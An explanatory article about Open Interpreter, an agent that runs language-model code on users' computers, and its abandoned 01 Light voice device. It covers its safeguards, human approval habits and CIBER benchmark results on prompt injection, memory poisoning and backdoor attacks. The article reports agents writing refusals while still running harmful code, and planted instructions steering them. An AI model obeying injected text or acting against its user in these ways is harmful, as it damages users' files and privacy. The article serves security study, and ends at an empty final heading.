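# Open Interpreter: an open-source agent that runs a language model's code on the user's own computer

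## What is Open Interpreter, and how does it run a model's code?

Open Interpreter is a free, open-source program that lets a language model write code and run it on the user's own computer. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on text that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a request. By itself, the model can write the Python code for a chart, but a person has to copy the code, run it and report any errors. Open Interpreter does this instead. It connects the model to Python, the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) and several other programming languages on the machine, and it returns the results so that the model can take another step. A language model that uses tools to act, reads the results and decides what to do next is called an agent.

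The developer Killian Lucas released the program in 2023, and the Open Interpreter project published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies. The original is a Python program. By mid-2026 the name had passed to a coding agent written in Rust, which has a different design. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes the Rust agent as a fork, or separately developed copy, of OpenAI's Codex. The loop and the screen control that first made the name known are features of the Python version.

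### The limits it answered

Open Interpreter was modeled on Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature. OpenAI released Code Interpreter as an alpha in March 2023 and as a beta for paying subscribers in July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). A subscriber could upload a spreadsheet and ask a question about it, and ChatGPT would write Python code and run it on OpenAI's servers. The code ran in what OpenAI called a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment". A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. The Decoder reported that network controls in OpenAI's sandbox kept the code off the internet. More than 300 software packages came preinstalled, and users could not add others, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Code Interpreter*.

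The description of version 0.1.0 presented Lucas's project as a way around these restrictions. It listed the lack of internet access and the fixed set of packages, along with a 100 MB cap on uploads, a 120-second limit on running time, and the loss of all generated files when a session's environment shut down. (Beebom found no official statement of a file-size limit, so the 100 MB figure may be what users had run into.) These limits came from OpenAI's servers, so running the code on the user's own machine removed them.

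Open Interpreter avoids the restrictions of OpenAI's Code Interpreter by running code on the user's own computer, but this also removes the protection of OpenAI's sandbox. The firewall that stopped Code Interpreter from downloading a dataset also stopped it from sending a private file elsewhere. A mistake that would have deleted only an uploaded copy on OpenAI's server can delete the original on the user's laptop.

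OpenAI has since loosened some of its rules. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's environment could run shell commands, fetch files from the web and install packages through an intermediary server, though the code still could not make outside connections directly. By late August 2026 the package installs had apparently stopped working, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Willison's later tests. A separate product, ChatGPT Work, runs code with internet access. Its desktop app can also use local files with the user's permission, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quoted in July. The contrast that gave Open Interpreter its purpose is therefore with ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

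The project's code repository dates from July 2023, the month of OpenAI's beta. Version 0.1.0 appeared around the start of September, though secondary accounts disagree about the day. Its release notes list changes since version 0.0.297, so numbered builds already existed, and any single launch date is partly a matter of choice.

### From request to result

The user starts a session by entering `interpreter` in the terminal, the window for typed commands, and then types a request in plain language. The Python version adds the request to a list of messages that begins with the system message, a set of standing instructions for the model. Users can add their own instructions to the system message, such as which languages they prefer. An example in Open Interpreter's *Basic Usage* tells the model to add `-y` to shell commands so that the user doesn't have to confirm them.

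The program sends the whole list to the model, along with a description of one function that the model may request. In version 0.1.0 this function was `exec()`, which took the name of a language and a block of code. By version 0.1.14 it was called `execute`, and the permitted languages were Python, R, shell, AppleScript, JavaScript, HTML and PowerShell.

Programmers call this technique function calling, a slightly misleading name because the model doesn't call any functions itself. According to the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, the model only produces text that requests a function. The surrounding software runs the function and feeds the result back. For models that don't support function calling, Open Interpreter's *All Settings* describes a fallback, which is an extra instruction in the system message to put code in a marked block with the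 language at the top.

Open Interpreter's *Streaming Response* traces one request, "What's 34/24?", through the rest of the cycle. The model emits the Python expression `34 / 24` a few characters at a time. Once the block is complete, and before anything runs, the program issues a confirmation object containing the code. In the terminal, the user sees the block and the confirmation prompt, where they choose whether to run it. A developer who streams the Python version's output into another program receives the object instead, and has to write the check that stops the run. If the code runs, the program reports which line is active and then passes on the output, 1.4166666666666667. The model reads that number and writes a closing sentence that gives the result as approximately 1.42.

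The code runs with the user's own permissions, so it can open, change or delete anything the user can, and it can access the internet. The approval prompt appears once per block of code, so one approval covers every line in the block.

Open Interpreter is an agent, and more than a code generator, because it sends the output of the code back to the model. After each run, the Python version wraps the output in a short template and asks the model what it means and what should come next, "if anything, or are we done?" By default, the program labels this message as coming from the user, so the model receives the output in the same form as the person's own typing. If the code printed nothing, the program tells the model that the code ran and produced no text.

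When a block fails because, for example, a package is missing or a file name is wrong, the program returns the error message to the model. The model can then write a corrected block, and the program again asks the user whether to run it. The cycle normally ends when the model replies with a message and no code. The `--loop` setting continues it until the model's reply marks the task as complete or failed. Another setting caps the session's spending in dollars, which is useful because each extra round with a commercial model is another paid request.

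The program keeps the message list from one block to the next, so the model can refer back to earlier code and results. Files also remain, since they are on the user's disk, and so do Python variables, because the program keeps the Python process open between blocks. A change in version 0.1.15, listed in Open Interpreter's *Releases*, closes that process when the user resets the chat. Each HTML block, however, runs from scratch, so in vision mode the program instructs the model to write out the full page every time. A new chat in the terminal starts without the messages from the last one, but the program saves old conversations to disk and the user can reopen them.

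### Finding the largest files on a desktop

*open-interpreter* (Willison, 2024) describes a trial of the Python version on 24 November 2024. Willison published the full transcript under the username simonw (2024). He gave the program a key to OpenAI's paid service so that it could use the model GPT-4o, then typed "find largest files on my desktop".

The model first wrote a plan with five steps: find the Desktop folder, list the files in it, get their sizes, sort them and display the largest. Then it produced a first block of Python:

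```python
import os

desktop_path = os.path.join(os.path.expanduser('~'), 'Desktop')
desktop_path
```

The `~` stands for the user's home folder. The code joins it to "Desktop" and displays the resulting path. The question "Would you like to run this code? (y/n)" appeared below the block, and Willison typed `y`. The output was `/Users/simon/Desktop`, which was not available to the model until the code ran.

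With the location in hand, the model wrote a longer second block. Its central line was this:

```python
for root, dirs, files in os.walk(desktop_path):
```

This code visited the Desktop folder and every folder inside it, and recorded each file's size in bytes. It then sorted the files by size and kept the five largest. It also imported `os` and set `desktop_path`, which the first block had already done. Willison typed `y` again.

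The raw output listed five files by full path and size, the first at 4,063,162,333 bytes. The model turned this into a numbered list: a screen recording of 4.06 GB, a podcast video of 1.18 GB, a third video of 1.01 GB, and two more screen recordings of about 356 MB and 290 MB. The user made one request and gave two approvals in the whole exchange.

The list at the end is the model's restatement of the output, and it differs from the original in small ways. It omits that all five files were in a folder named Archive on the desktop, and it shortens `simon-Gergely-Orosz-podcast.mp4` to `Gergely-Orosz-podcast.mp4`. These errors don't matter to someone who wants to know what is filling the disk, but the raw output is a safer guide for deleting files.

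Both blocks only read from the disk. A block that erased the five videos would have come with the same question.

### Hosted and local models

In Willison's test, the code ran on his computer, while GPT-4o, a hosted model, ran on its provider's servers and received each request over the internet. The Python version connects to models through LiteLLM, a software library that supports more than a hundred of them, and the user can switch models by changing a single setting.

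With a hosted model, some data has to leave the user's computer. Open Interpreter's *FAQ* says that the program sends the user's messages and custom instructions to the model. It does not state that the program also sends the code's output, but the loop could not work otherwise. OpenAI therefore received the path of Willison's Desktop folder, which included his username, and the names of five of his files. It did not receive the videos, because the code checked only their sizes. If he had asked for a summary of a contract, the code would have had to print the contract's text, and OpenAI would have received that too.

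The project also collected some data through telemetry (automatic usage reporting), which anonymously recorded that someone had sent a message and reported the text of errors. Users could turn telemetry off. In late 2024 the project offered a free hosted model named `i` and notified users at start-up that it would train on their conversations with the model.

Open Interpreter can also use a local model. The command `interpreter --local` connects it to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In version 0.1.0, this was Code Llama, a model for writing code. Open Interpreter's *Running Locally* later listed Ollama, Llamafile, Jan and LM Studio as programs that can supply a model. With a local model, the user's messages stay on the machine, but the code it writes has the same permissions as code from any other model and can still access the internet.

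The developers wrote that local models "benefit from more coercion and guidance", so the Python version has templates that add text to the conversation. One wraps every request in a reminder to answer with code in a particular format, and another adds a question after each output about what code to run next. The developers conceded that this extra text can make the conversation less natural. They also suggested a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) for most home computers, because memory is limited.

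### Control of the screen, mouse and keyboard

Code run in a terminal can reach files and websites, but many programs can only be controlled through their windows and buttons. In January 2024 the project released version 0.2.0, a rewrite of almost every component. Open Interpreter's *The New Computer Update* introduced the Computer API, a set of ready-made functions that let the model's code operate the machine much as a person would.

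The function `computer.display.view()` takes a screenshot, and `computer.mouse.click()` clicks on a pair of coordinates, an icon that matches a description, or words on the screen. To find the words, the program runs text recognition on a screenshot, according to Open Interpreter's *Computer API*. Other functions type into the active window or read the clipboard. At first, the mouse functions relied on tools hosted on the project's server. A later release added a model named `point`, which could locate text and icons while running on the user's own hardware, and functions for the Mac's mail, text messages, contacts and calendar.

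To use all this, the user starts the program with `--os` and a model that can interpret images. OpenAI's later guide to the same technique, *Computer use*, describes the general cycle, in which the software carries out the actions the model requests and sends back a new screenshot, until the model requests no more actions. Open Interpreter's version expresses each action, such as a mouse click, as a line of Python code.

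Willison's second code block measured every file on his desktop at once and returned exact numbers, whereas after a click the model has to interpret another screenshot to learn whether it worked. If a window has moved or a dialog has appeared since that screenshot, the next click may land on the wrong thing. With a hosted model, the provider also receives whatever is on the display in each screenshot, including material the task doesn't require.

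Open Interpreter's *OS mode* calls the mode "highly experimental" and describes ways to avoid using the mouse, such as opening a Mac application through the system's search box or putting a query straight into a web address. The developers evidently preferred these shortcuts where they were available. The mode worked with only one display.

Screen control is also harder to judge from the code. Anyone who can read Python can see which file a deletion command will remove, but they can't tell what `computer.mouse.click("OK")` will do without knowing what is on the screen at that moment. The Mac functions are easier to judge. For example, `computer.mail.send()` takes the recipient, subject, text and any attachments as inputs, so the user can read the whole email before it is sent.

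## How much protection does the confirmation prompt give?

The confirmation prompt protects people who can read code and check each block before they approve it. Other users get much less protection. In the Python version's default setup, the only other safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and in attack tests published in 2026, the models refused less than a quarter of the time. Stronger safeguards exist, but the user has to set them up, and none protects completely.

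### The safeguards and their limits

Companies such as OpenAI train their models to refuse harmful requests, as part of what AI developers call alignment. Open Interpreter's developers described the model's alignment as a primary safety mechanism in their introduction to safety. For example, they said GPT-4 refuses to run `rm -rf /`, a shell command meant to delete everything on the disk. They acknowledged that local models such as Mistral have "little or no alignment". They again recommended GPT-4 in their advice on using models safely, but warned that models make mistakes and that people can trick them.

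`rm -rf /` is easy to recognize as dangerous because the command is notorious and almost nobody has a good reason to run it. Most deletions are ordinary commands, and whether they do harm depends on which files the user wants to keep, which the model may not know.

If the model writes harmful code, the confirmation prompt is the next barrier. The developers called it a simple measure that "can prevent a lot of accidents". The `auto_run` setting turns it off, so each code block runs without the user's approval. The project's example instruction to add `-y` to shell commands also bypasses the separate confirmation prompts that some shell programs show before making changes.

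Safe mode adds a code scanner, Semgrep, a separate program that searches source code for patterns linked to known vulnerabilities. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* lists three settings: `off`, the default; `ask`, which offers to scan the code; and `auto`, which scans it without asking. Safe mode also disables `auto_run`. The developers labelled it experimental and said that it guarantees neither safety nor security. Such a scanner can recognise insecure coding patterns, but a line that deletes old tax returns can look just like one that deletes temporary files. Willison was unconvinced by the scanning approach and thought a sandbox would be much more robust, though he added that sandboxing Python is still very difficult.

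The developers also suggested checking software packages with GuardDog, a tool that looks for malicious ones. The user adds an instruction to the system message telling the model to run GuardDog before it installs anything, so the check happens only if the model follows the instruction. However, Open Interpreter's settings guide advises against editing the system message, because users who edit it stop receiving the project's updates to it.

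Docker provides real isolation by running programs in a container, a closed Linux environment with its own files. Open Interpreter's guide to isolation calls this kind of separation "by far the safest way" to run the program. Support for Docker was experimental. According to Open Interpreter's *Docker*, the user has to install Docker Desktop, write a configuration file and enter three commands, and some of the program's options then stop working. The container starts with no access to the user's files. To give it access, the user "mounts" a folder, which makes the real folder, not a copy, available inside the container, so code can change or delete whatever is in it. The published commands also don't limit network access, so code could send a mounted file elsewhere.

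The other form of isolation is E2B, a cloud service that runs code in a sandbox on its own machines. Open Interpreter's *Custom Languages* explains how to replace the program's normal Python with a version that runs in the cloud. This covers only Python. Shell and JavaScript blocks still run on the user's computer, and the model chooses the language of each block, so it could still delete the user's files with a shell command. It may well try the shell if it can't find those files from the remote Python session.

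The developers' first piece of advice was to avoid risky tasks. They also disclaimed responsibility for any damage and told users to understand the code before running it.

### An obvious deletion and a hidden one

That last instruction is reasonable for some blocks of code. Suppose a user asks for help freeing disk space and the model writes one line:

```shell
rm -r ~/Desktop/Archive
```

A user who knows that `rm` removes files can refuse to run the command, and one who doesn't may still recognise the name of a folder they want to keep and stop to ask.

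Now suppose the user wants several thousand photographs sorted into folders by year. The model writes eighty lines that read the date of each picture, create the folders and handle errors. Near the end is this line:

```python
os.replace(photo, os.path.join(year_folder, name))
```

The script moves each picture into the right folder. But if two cameras each produced an `IMG_0001.jpg` in the same year, the second picture overwrites the first without warning. The word "delete" never appears in the script, so a non-programmer would have no reason to object, and many programmers would miss the problem on a quick reading.

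The project promoted the Python version for tasks like this second one. Its README describes a "natural-language interface to your computer's general-purpose capabilities" and gives editing photos, videos and PDFs as examples. Asking in plain language helps people who can't write code the most, but they are also the least able to check the code the model writes.

Harmful code can also be deliberate. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. These instructions can reach the model through Open Interpreter's loop, because the model receives a code block's output much as it receives the user's own messages. The user still sees the next block and a confirmation prompt before it runs, but may never have seen the text that led the model to write that code, so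 a harmful step can look like the next part of the task.

### How people answer approval prompts

The best evidence on whether people read such prompts comes from later coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, so they do object when asked about the direction of the work.

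Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects at home. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because the stakes stayed the same, although paid testers may also get bored.

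*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that 64% reported often approving at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant.

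Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, in case heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

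*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The agents may have improved over the period, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Still, these reviewers could take hours over a decision, whereas someone at a confirmation prompt is waiting for a task to finish.

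Many people turn confirmation prompts off. New Claude Code users let the agent run without asking for approval throughout about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Many users had also written rules that approve any Python program in advance, which the company considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. In the Python version of Open Interpreter, the `auto_run` setting lets all code run without confirmation.

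These habits probably carry over to Open Interpreter, and its prompt may encourage them. The Python version required Willison to approve even the block that only looked up a folder's location, and users who keep approving harmless code get used to typing `y`. By contrast, Claude Code's manual mode runs simple read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Short sessions like Willison's do leave less time for the habit to form. But the people in these studies were mostly developers or professional testers, and users who can't read code are unlikely to do better.

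### What the CIBER tests found

Ba, Li and Li (February 2026) used *CIBER*, a benchmark of 25 risk scenarios such as deleting files and reading sensitive ones, to test how often attackers could get Open Interpreter to do harm. They ran each scenario 30 times for every combination of attack and model, so each attack's figure for a model comes from 750 tests. They ran the agents in Docker containers and checked the containers for damage, because a model can write a refusal and run the code anyway.

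There were four types of attack. Direct prompt injection puts the harmful instruction in the user's request, and indirect prompt injection puts it in the results that the agent reads. Memory poisoning forges the conversation history. A backdoor is a rule hidden in the system message and set off by a trigger word. The table gives the success rates of attacks written in plain language and each model's overall refusal rate. The last row is for OpenCodeInterpreter, a separate system with a similar name.

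| System and model | Direct | Indirect | Memory poisoning | Backdoor | Overall success | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Interpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% | 28.5% | 63.2% | 1.1% |
| Open Interpreter, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 59.3% | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Open Interpreter, GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 48.0% | 22.5% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 62.0% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 12.4% |

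The remaining tests ended with neither damage nor a refusal, for instance because the harmful code failed or the backdoor's trigger had no effect.

Memory poisoning and backdoors require an attacker who can already alter the conversation history or the system message, which would be unusual on a private laptop. Excluding them doesn't improve Open Interpreter's results much, since direct and indirect attacks alone succeeded in 56% to 70% of tests, depending on the model.

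The developers seem wrong to rely on these models' refusals. GPT-4o refused 5.7% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo almost never did. Alignment helps, since GPT-5-mini refused far more often and had the lowest attack success rate, but nearly half of the attacks on GPT-5-mini still worked.

The evidence supports the example of `rm -rf /` better than the general claim. CIBER did not include GPT-4, but Ba and colleagues found that agents across the two systems mostly blocked openly destructive commands. The agents did badly when an operation looked normal and only the context made it harmful, as with reading a private file. Their refusals were therefore least reliable where the user most needed help, since a careful user could also spot an openly destructive command.

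None of these three models is current, and newer ones may resist attacks much better. In a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, indirect prompt injections succeeded 0.09% of the time against its latest models with permission checks off, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex. The test used different agents and different attacks, which the testers had tuned against an older Anthropic model, so its rates aren't comparable with CIBER's. But CIBER's figures may not hold for Open Interpreter with a late-2026 model, and the choice of model still makes a large difference.

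The CIBER tests also provide little evidence about the confirmation prompt. Ba and colleagues describe an automated procedure with no step in which a person approves code. They mention human approval only among their recommended defences, as a check before an agent turns outside data into code. Their results therefore show how much harm the prompt would have to stop, and apply most closely to the Python version with `auto_run` on, or with a user who always types `y`.

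If Open Interpreter's users caught harmful code as often as Anthropic's testers did, the confirmation prompt would lower the attack success rate for GPT-5-mini from 48.0% to about 41%, by a rough calculation. A programmer who read every line could lower it much further, especially for openly destructive commands, though the models already caught most of those.

### Does a safer design set a floor?

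Ba and colleagues argue that a system's architecture can provide a "safety floor", a minimum of protection that holds even when the model fails to recognise a threat. OpenCodeInterpreter checks code for forbidden commands before running it in a sandbox. By their account, Open Interpreter has no such filter between the model and the terminal. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on both systems to separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

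The results give this claim limited support. OpenCodeInterpreter's overall attack success rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower than Open Interpreter's. It did much better on memory poisoning and somewhat better on direct injection, but worse on indirect injection and backdoors. A floor should hold against more than one or two kinds of attack. Without memory poisoning, the average attack success rate is 57.5% for OpenCodeInterpreter and 55.2% for Open Interpreter.

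The comparison is also uneven. In the indirect tests, the researchers put the harmful code directly into the step that runs it in OpenCodeInterpreter, so its model had no chance to refuse, while Open Interpreter's model had to write the code itself. The backdoor result has a different cause. GPT-3.5-Turbo acted on the trigger more often in OpenCodeInterpreter (65.9% of tests, against 45.3% in Open Interpreter), but once it did, the attack succeeded slightly less often than in Open Interpreter.

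OpenCodeInterpreter's own specially trained models had lower overall rates, between 49.3% and 52.6%. Much of the difference came from the backdoor tests, which they almost never failed. Ba and colleagues concluded that these smaller models couldn't follow the backdoor's instructions. On the other three attacks, the models averaged between 66% and 69%, compared with 59% for GPT-5-mini on Open Interpreter.

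These results aren't evidence against sandboxing in general, because CIBER measured whether an attack did damage inside a test container. The containers kept that damage away from the researchers' own machines. For someone running Open Interpreter, the main benefit of a container is that a successful attack can't reach the rest of the computer, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

### The case for running without a sandbox

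Open Interpreter is meant to give a language model access to the user's real files and programs. If Willison had asked for the largest files on his desktop from inside a new Docker container, the code would not have found his desktop. Code in such a container also could not control the user's own browser or send an email from the Mac's mail program. The developers acknowledged that isolation "can be limiting", depending on the task. Running the code directly on the computer can be sensible for a programmer who reads each block and keeps backups.

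The main objection is that the protection depends on the judgment of a model or a tired person. In March 2026, writing about Claude Code's automated check, Willison said he still wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections "in a deterministic way". A fixed rule against opening a folder applies even if the planted text is persuasive or the user has already approved many prompts.

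A sandbox can also make the remaining prompts more useful. Anthropic offers one in Claude Code partly to reduce permission requests, since commands that stay within set limits don't need individual approval. The Rust version of Open Interpreter also has a built-in sandbox, according to Real Python. Users of the Python version can get some of the same protection by copying the files for a task into a new folder and mounting only that folder in Docker. The code then can't reach the originals, but the user has to know in advance which files the task will need, and the code can still send anything in the copied folder over the network.

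## What was the 01 Light, and what happened to it?

The 01 Light was a small push-to-talk device for controlling a home computer by voice. It relied on the Python version of Open Interpreter, which ran on that computer and carried out the owner's requests without a confirmation prompt. The company behind the program, Open Interpreter, Inc., began taking preorders on 21 March 2024. On 9 September it announced that it was refunding all of them and launching a phone app.

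The company promised in its launch post that the device could see the computer's screen, use its apps and learn new skills (quoted in Kudalkar, 2024, *Open Interpreter’s 01 Light AI Assistant is like Iron Man’s JARVIS*). The launch video showed it learning to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. It cost $99, or $109 with shipping (Basheer, 2024, *This New Pocket-Sized AI Agent Lets You Voice-Control Your Laptop*).

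The 01 Light had 1,000 preorders one day after its launch, according to a count from Lucas reported in PicoBlog's *What is Open Interpreter and its first 01 Light AI Device?* (2024). That would be about $99,000 in orders, excluding shipping, though the preorder count is the company's own.

### From the button to the spoken reply

The device did very little computing. It contained an ESP32, an inexpensive chip with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that is not nearly powerful enough to run a language model. The device recorded the owner's voice, sent the sound to the home computer and played the answer.

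In one launch example, the owner held down the button, asked for the weather and let go. The device sent the recording over Wi-Fi or a phone's hotspot to the 01 server, a program on the home computer. To make the server reachable from outside the house, the owner could use ngrok, which gives a program on a private computer a public web address. Open Interpreter's README from the preorder period, *The open-source language model computer*, explains how to enter that address while connecting the device to Wi-Fi.

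Speech recognition then turned the recording into text, which the server passed to Open Interpreter. As in the terminal, the model wrote code and the home computer ran it. In the demonstration Campbell describes in *Voice-Controlled AI Gadgets Could Fix the Worst Part of Using a Computer*, the computer opened Chrome, went to the Weather Channel's website and read off the forecast. A speech synthesiser turned the model's answer into sound, which the server sent back to the device.

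The code always ran on the home computer when the owner used their own server. The other steps could use hosted services or local software:

| Step | Hosted options | Local options |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Deepgram | Whisper |
| Language model | GPT-4o, in the supplied settings | An open-weight model |
| Speech synthesis | OpenAI or ElevenLabs | Coqui |

The 01 Light ran locally only if the owner chose local software for every step, although Campbell wrote that it could control a computer "entirely locally" and PicoBlog repeated a claim that everything ran locally. The standard setup instructions asked for a key to OpenAI's paid service, so OpenAI would receive the owner's requests and any information in the code's output.

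Kudalkar reported that the device could also work without a home computer by connecting to the company's systems, but Campbell described this as something that might come later.

### The plan for a "GNU/Linux" of voice devices

The device was part of a larger effort called the 01 project. Its developers wanted to become "the GNU/Linux of this space", a reference to the free operating system that runs on many companies' hardware. They published the server software, the device's wiring diagrams and the design files for its case so that others could build their own versions or different devices that used the same server.

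People could build an 01 Light themselves from an M5Atom, a ready-made module that combines an ESP32 with a microphone, a speaker and a button. They copied the project's code into a free programming tool, added their Wi-Fi name and password and the address of their server, and loaded the result onto the module through a USB cable. People who only wanted to try the software didn't need a device, because holding down the spacebar on a Mac or Ubuntu computer worked like the button. The developers also planned a larger device, the 01 Heavy, that would run everything itself.

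Two better-known AI gadgets, the Rabbit R1 and Humane's Ai Pin, went on sale around the same time. The R1 was a $199 box with a screen, a camera and a push-to-talk button, according to TechSpot's *Sold out* and HotHardware's *Rabbit R1 Pocket AI Gadget Can Order Pizza, Play Music And More*, and it sold 10,000 units on its first day. The Ai Pin cost $700 and worked directly with online services. The 01 Light was cheaper than either and could use the files and programs on the owner's existing computer, but that computer had to be switched on.

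### Voice commands without a confirmation prompt

During the preorder period, the README included a prominent warning that the software "lacks basic safeguards". Until a stable version 1.0 was released, users were supposed to run it only on devices "without sensitive information or access to paid services".

Few buyers could have followed this advice and still used the 01 Light as advertised. The launch video showed it managing a calendar and sending emails, which requires a computer that has the owner's calendar and email account. Even the standard setup conflicted with the warning because it used an OpenAI key, which gives the computer access to a paid service.

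The software omitted the Python version's confirmation step. The 01 project's *Merge branch 'main' into manufacturing-report*, an update to the code and documentation, states that the 01 executes code "without showing it to you first". One settings file in the same update turns on `auto_run`. The model could still generate a question before acting, but nothing in those settings required it.

An approval prompt would have been awkward on a device with no screen. The owner could hardly review eighty lines of Python by ear, and a spoken summary would depend on the model to describe its own code correctly. But without a prompt, the owner relied mainly on the model to refuse harmful instructions. The supplied settings used GPT-4o, which rarely refused attacks in Ba and colleagues' later tests.

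Voice control also added a new source of mistakes, because the software could transcribe a file name incorrectly or misinterpret a loosely worded request. The developers acknowledged this and advised owners to start with simple, specific commands. They also warned about prompt injections hidden in emails, documents and websites.

The developers also recommended full backups, a firewall, regular checks for changed files and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that keeps its programs apart from the real one. These measures would limit the damage, but the developers wrote at the start of their advice that they could "somewhat" minimize the risks, and at the end that they could "significantly" reduce them. Like Docker, a virtual machine would cut the software off from the owner's calendar and files. The developers also suggested watching the system closely and being ready to stop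 the program, but people could not see the computer when they used the 01 Light away from home, which was its main selling point.

### An unfinished production model

The company hired Facture, a design firm in Seattle, to turn the prototype into a product. Open Interpreter's *Merge pull request #301 from OpenInterpreter/manufacturing-report* contains a report on this work up to June 2024, three months after preorders opened. By then, Facture had chosen the main chip, speaker and microphone, but it was still looking for a battery that would fit and had not picked the vibration motor or laid out the circuit board. In the requirements list, the speaker's minimum power and loudness were still marked "xx".

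One of the top-priority requirements on the list was that the microphone must never be on unless the owner was pressing the button. The security of data sent to and from the device had a lower priority. The team was to consider it "only after all P0 items are complete", where P0 meant essential features.

Radio approval was another obstacle. The United States limits how much radio energy a handheld device may expose its user to, and Facture could not find a suitable module with both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that was already approved for handheld use. It planned to reduce the chip's transmission power enough to exempt the device from a slow and expensive exposure test, although this would somewhat reduce performance.

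Facture collected prices from two laboratories. Without the exposure test, approval would cost $7,790 at one and $14,462 at the other. With it, the totals rose to $15,340 and $44,214, although the cheaper laboratory's price for the test was an unverified estimate. Spread over 1,000 devices, approval would cost about $8 to $44 each. The essential target was to make each device for under $70, so at a price of $99 the most expensive option could have used up the whole margin.

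The production model would also have depended more on a phone. Bluetooth was essential, while Wi-Fi had a lower priority. Facture planned a custom Bluetooth connection, which a phone app would also have had to support, because iPhones did not support the low-energy audio standard it first considered. Owners using Bluetooth would therefore have carried a phone that already had a microphone, a speaker, a battery and an internet connection. TechSpot had raised a similar issue with the Rabbit R1, asking whether its features could simply go into a smartphone app.

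### The refunds and the phone app

Open Interpreter wrote in its *Changelog* entry for 9 September 2024, "We're refunding all hardware orders and launching the 01 app." Facture's *AI Voice Interface* adds that the company decided to open the design completely and "focus on a software only approach". Neither source gives a reason. The unfinished parts, the cost of approval and the overlap with phones are all plausible reasons, and the overlap fits best with the decision to release an app, but this is an inference from the manufacturing report.

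None of these documents shows whether any buyer received a 01 Light. Open Interpreter's order terms set no delivery date and promised estimates "in the near future". A production model probably did not ship. The refund announcement came only about ten weeks after the end of June, and a US supplier needed 25 working days just to make the first samples of a moulded case. Prototypes did exist, and some people may have built their own devices from the published instructions.

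The refund offer was more generous than the one Humane made when it shut down the Ai Pin in February 2025. Most Ai Pin owners got nothing back, because only those still within a 90-day return period could claim a refund, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025). However, Humane's customers had used a working product for some months.

The 01 app let a phone do the device's job. Open Interpreter's *01 App* (2024) says it connected to a server on the home computer and let the user search and share files, work with email and calendars, and control lights or thermostats. The app was free, but setting up the server involved installing Python, downloading the project's code and obtaining keys for several online services. Open Interpreter's App Store listing, *01 Light* (2024), calls the app an early release "for developers and enthusiasts".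 By contrast, PicoBlog had repeated the claim at the launch that the 01 Light required no technical knowledge.

The app also sent more data to outside companies than a fully local setup. It used the Livekit server, which at the time worked only with hosted speech services. The company promised in its privacy policy to collect nothing from people who ran their own server, but their speech still went to Deepgram for recognition. The policy dates from 8 August, so the company was already preparing the app a month before it announced the refunds.

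The Livekit setup had a security weakness too. The 01 project's code protected voice sessions with the key `devkey` and the password `secret`, which anyone could read in the public repository. If an owner made the server available over the internet, a stranger who found its address could apparently have created a valid pass and joined a session with an assistant that could run code on the owner's computer.

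The company created the app's public code repository on 6 September 2024 and made the last recorded change 17 days later, on 23 September. An outside index showed no further changes as of March 2025. The App Store version reached 1.2, for which the only release note in Open Interpreter's *01 Light* is "Updated links!" The company may have continued some work in private, and none of these records includes an announcement that development had ended.

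The server software outlasted the app by at least a month. In October 2024 the developers added instructions for using OpenAI's Realtime API, which supports live spoken conversation with a model. The last dated file from that period in Open Interpreter's repository is from 28 October. The later README, Open Interpreter's *openinterpreter/01*, no longer offers preorders, but it keeps the safety warning and directs readers to instructions for building a 01 Light themselves.

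## How widely was it adopted, and what is Open Interpreter now?

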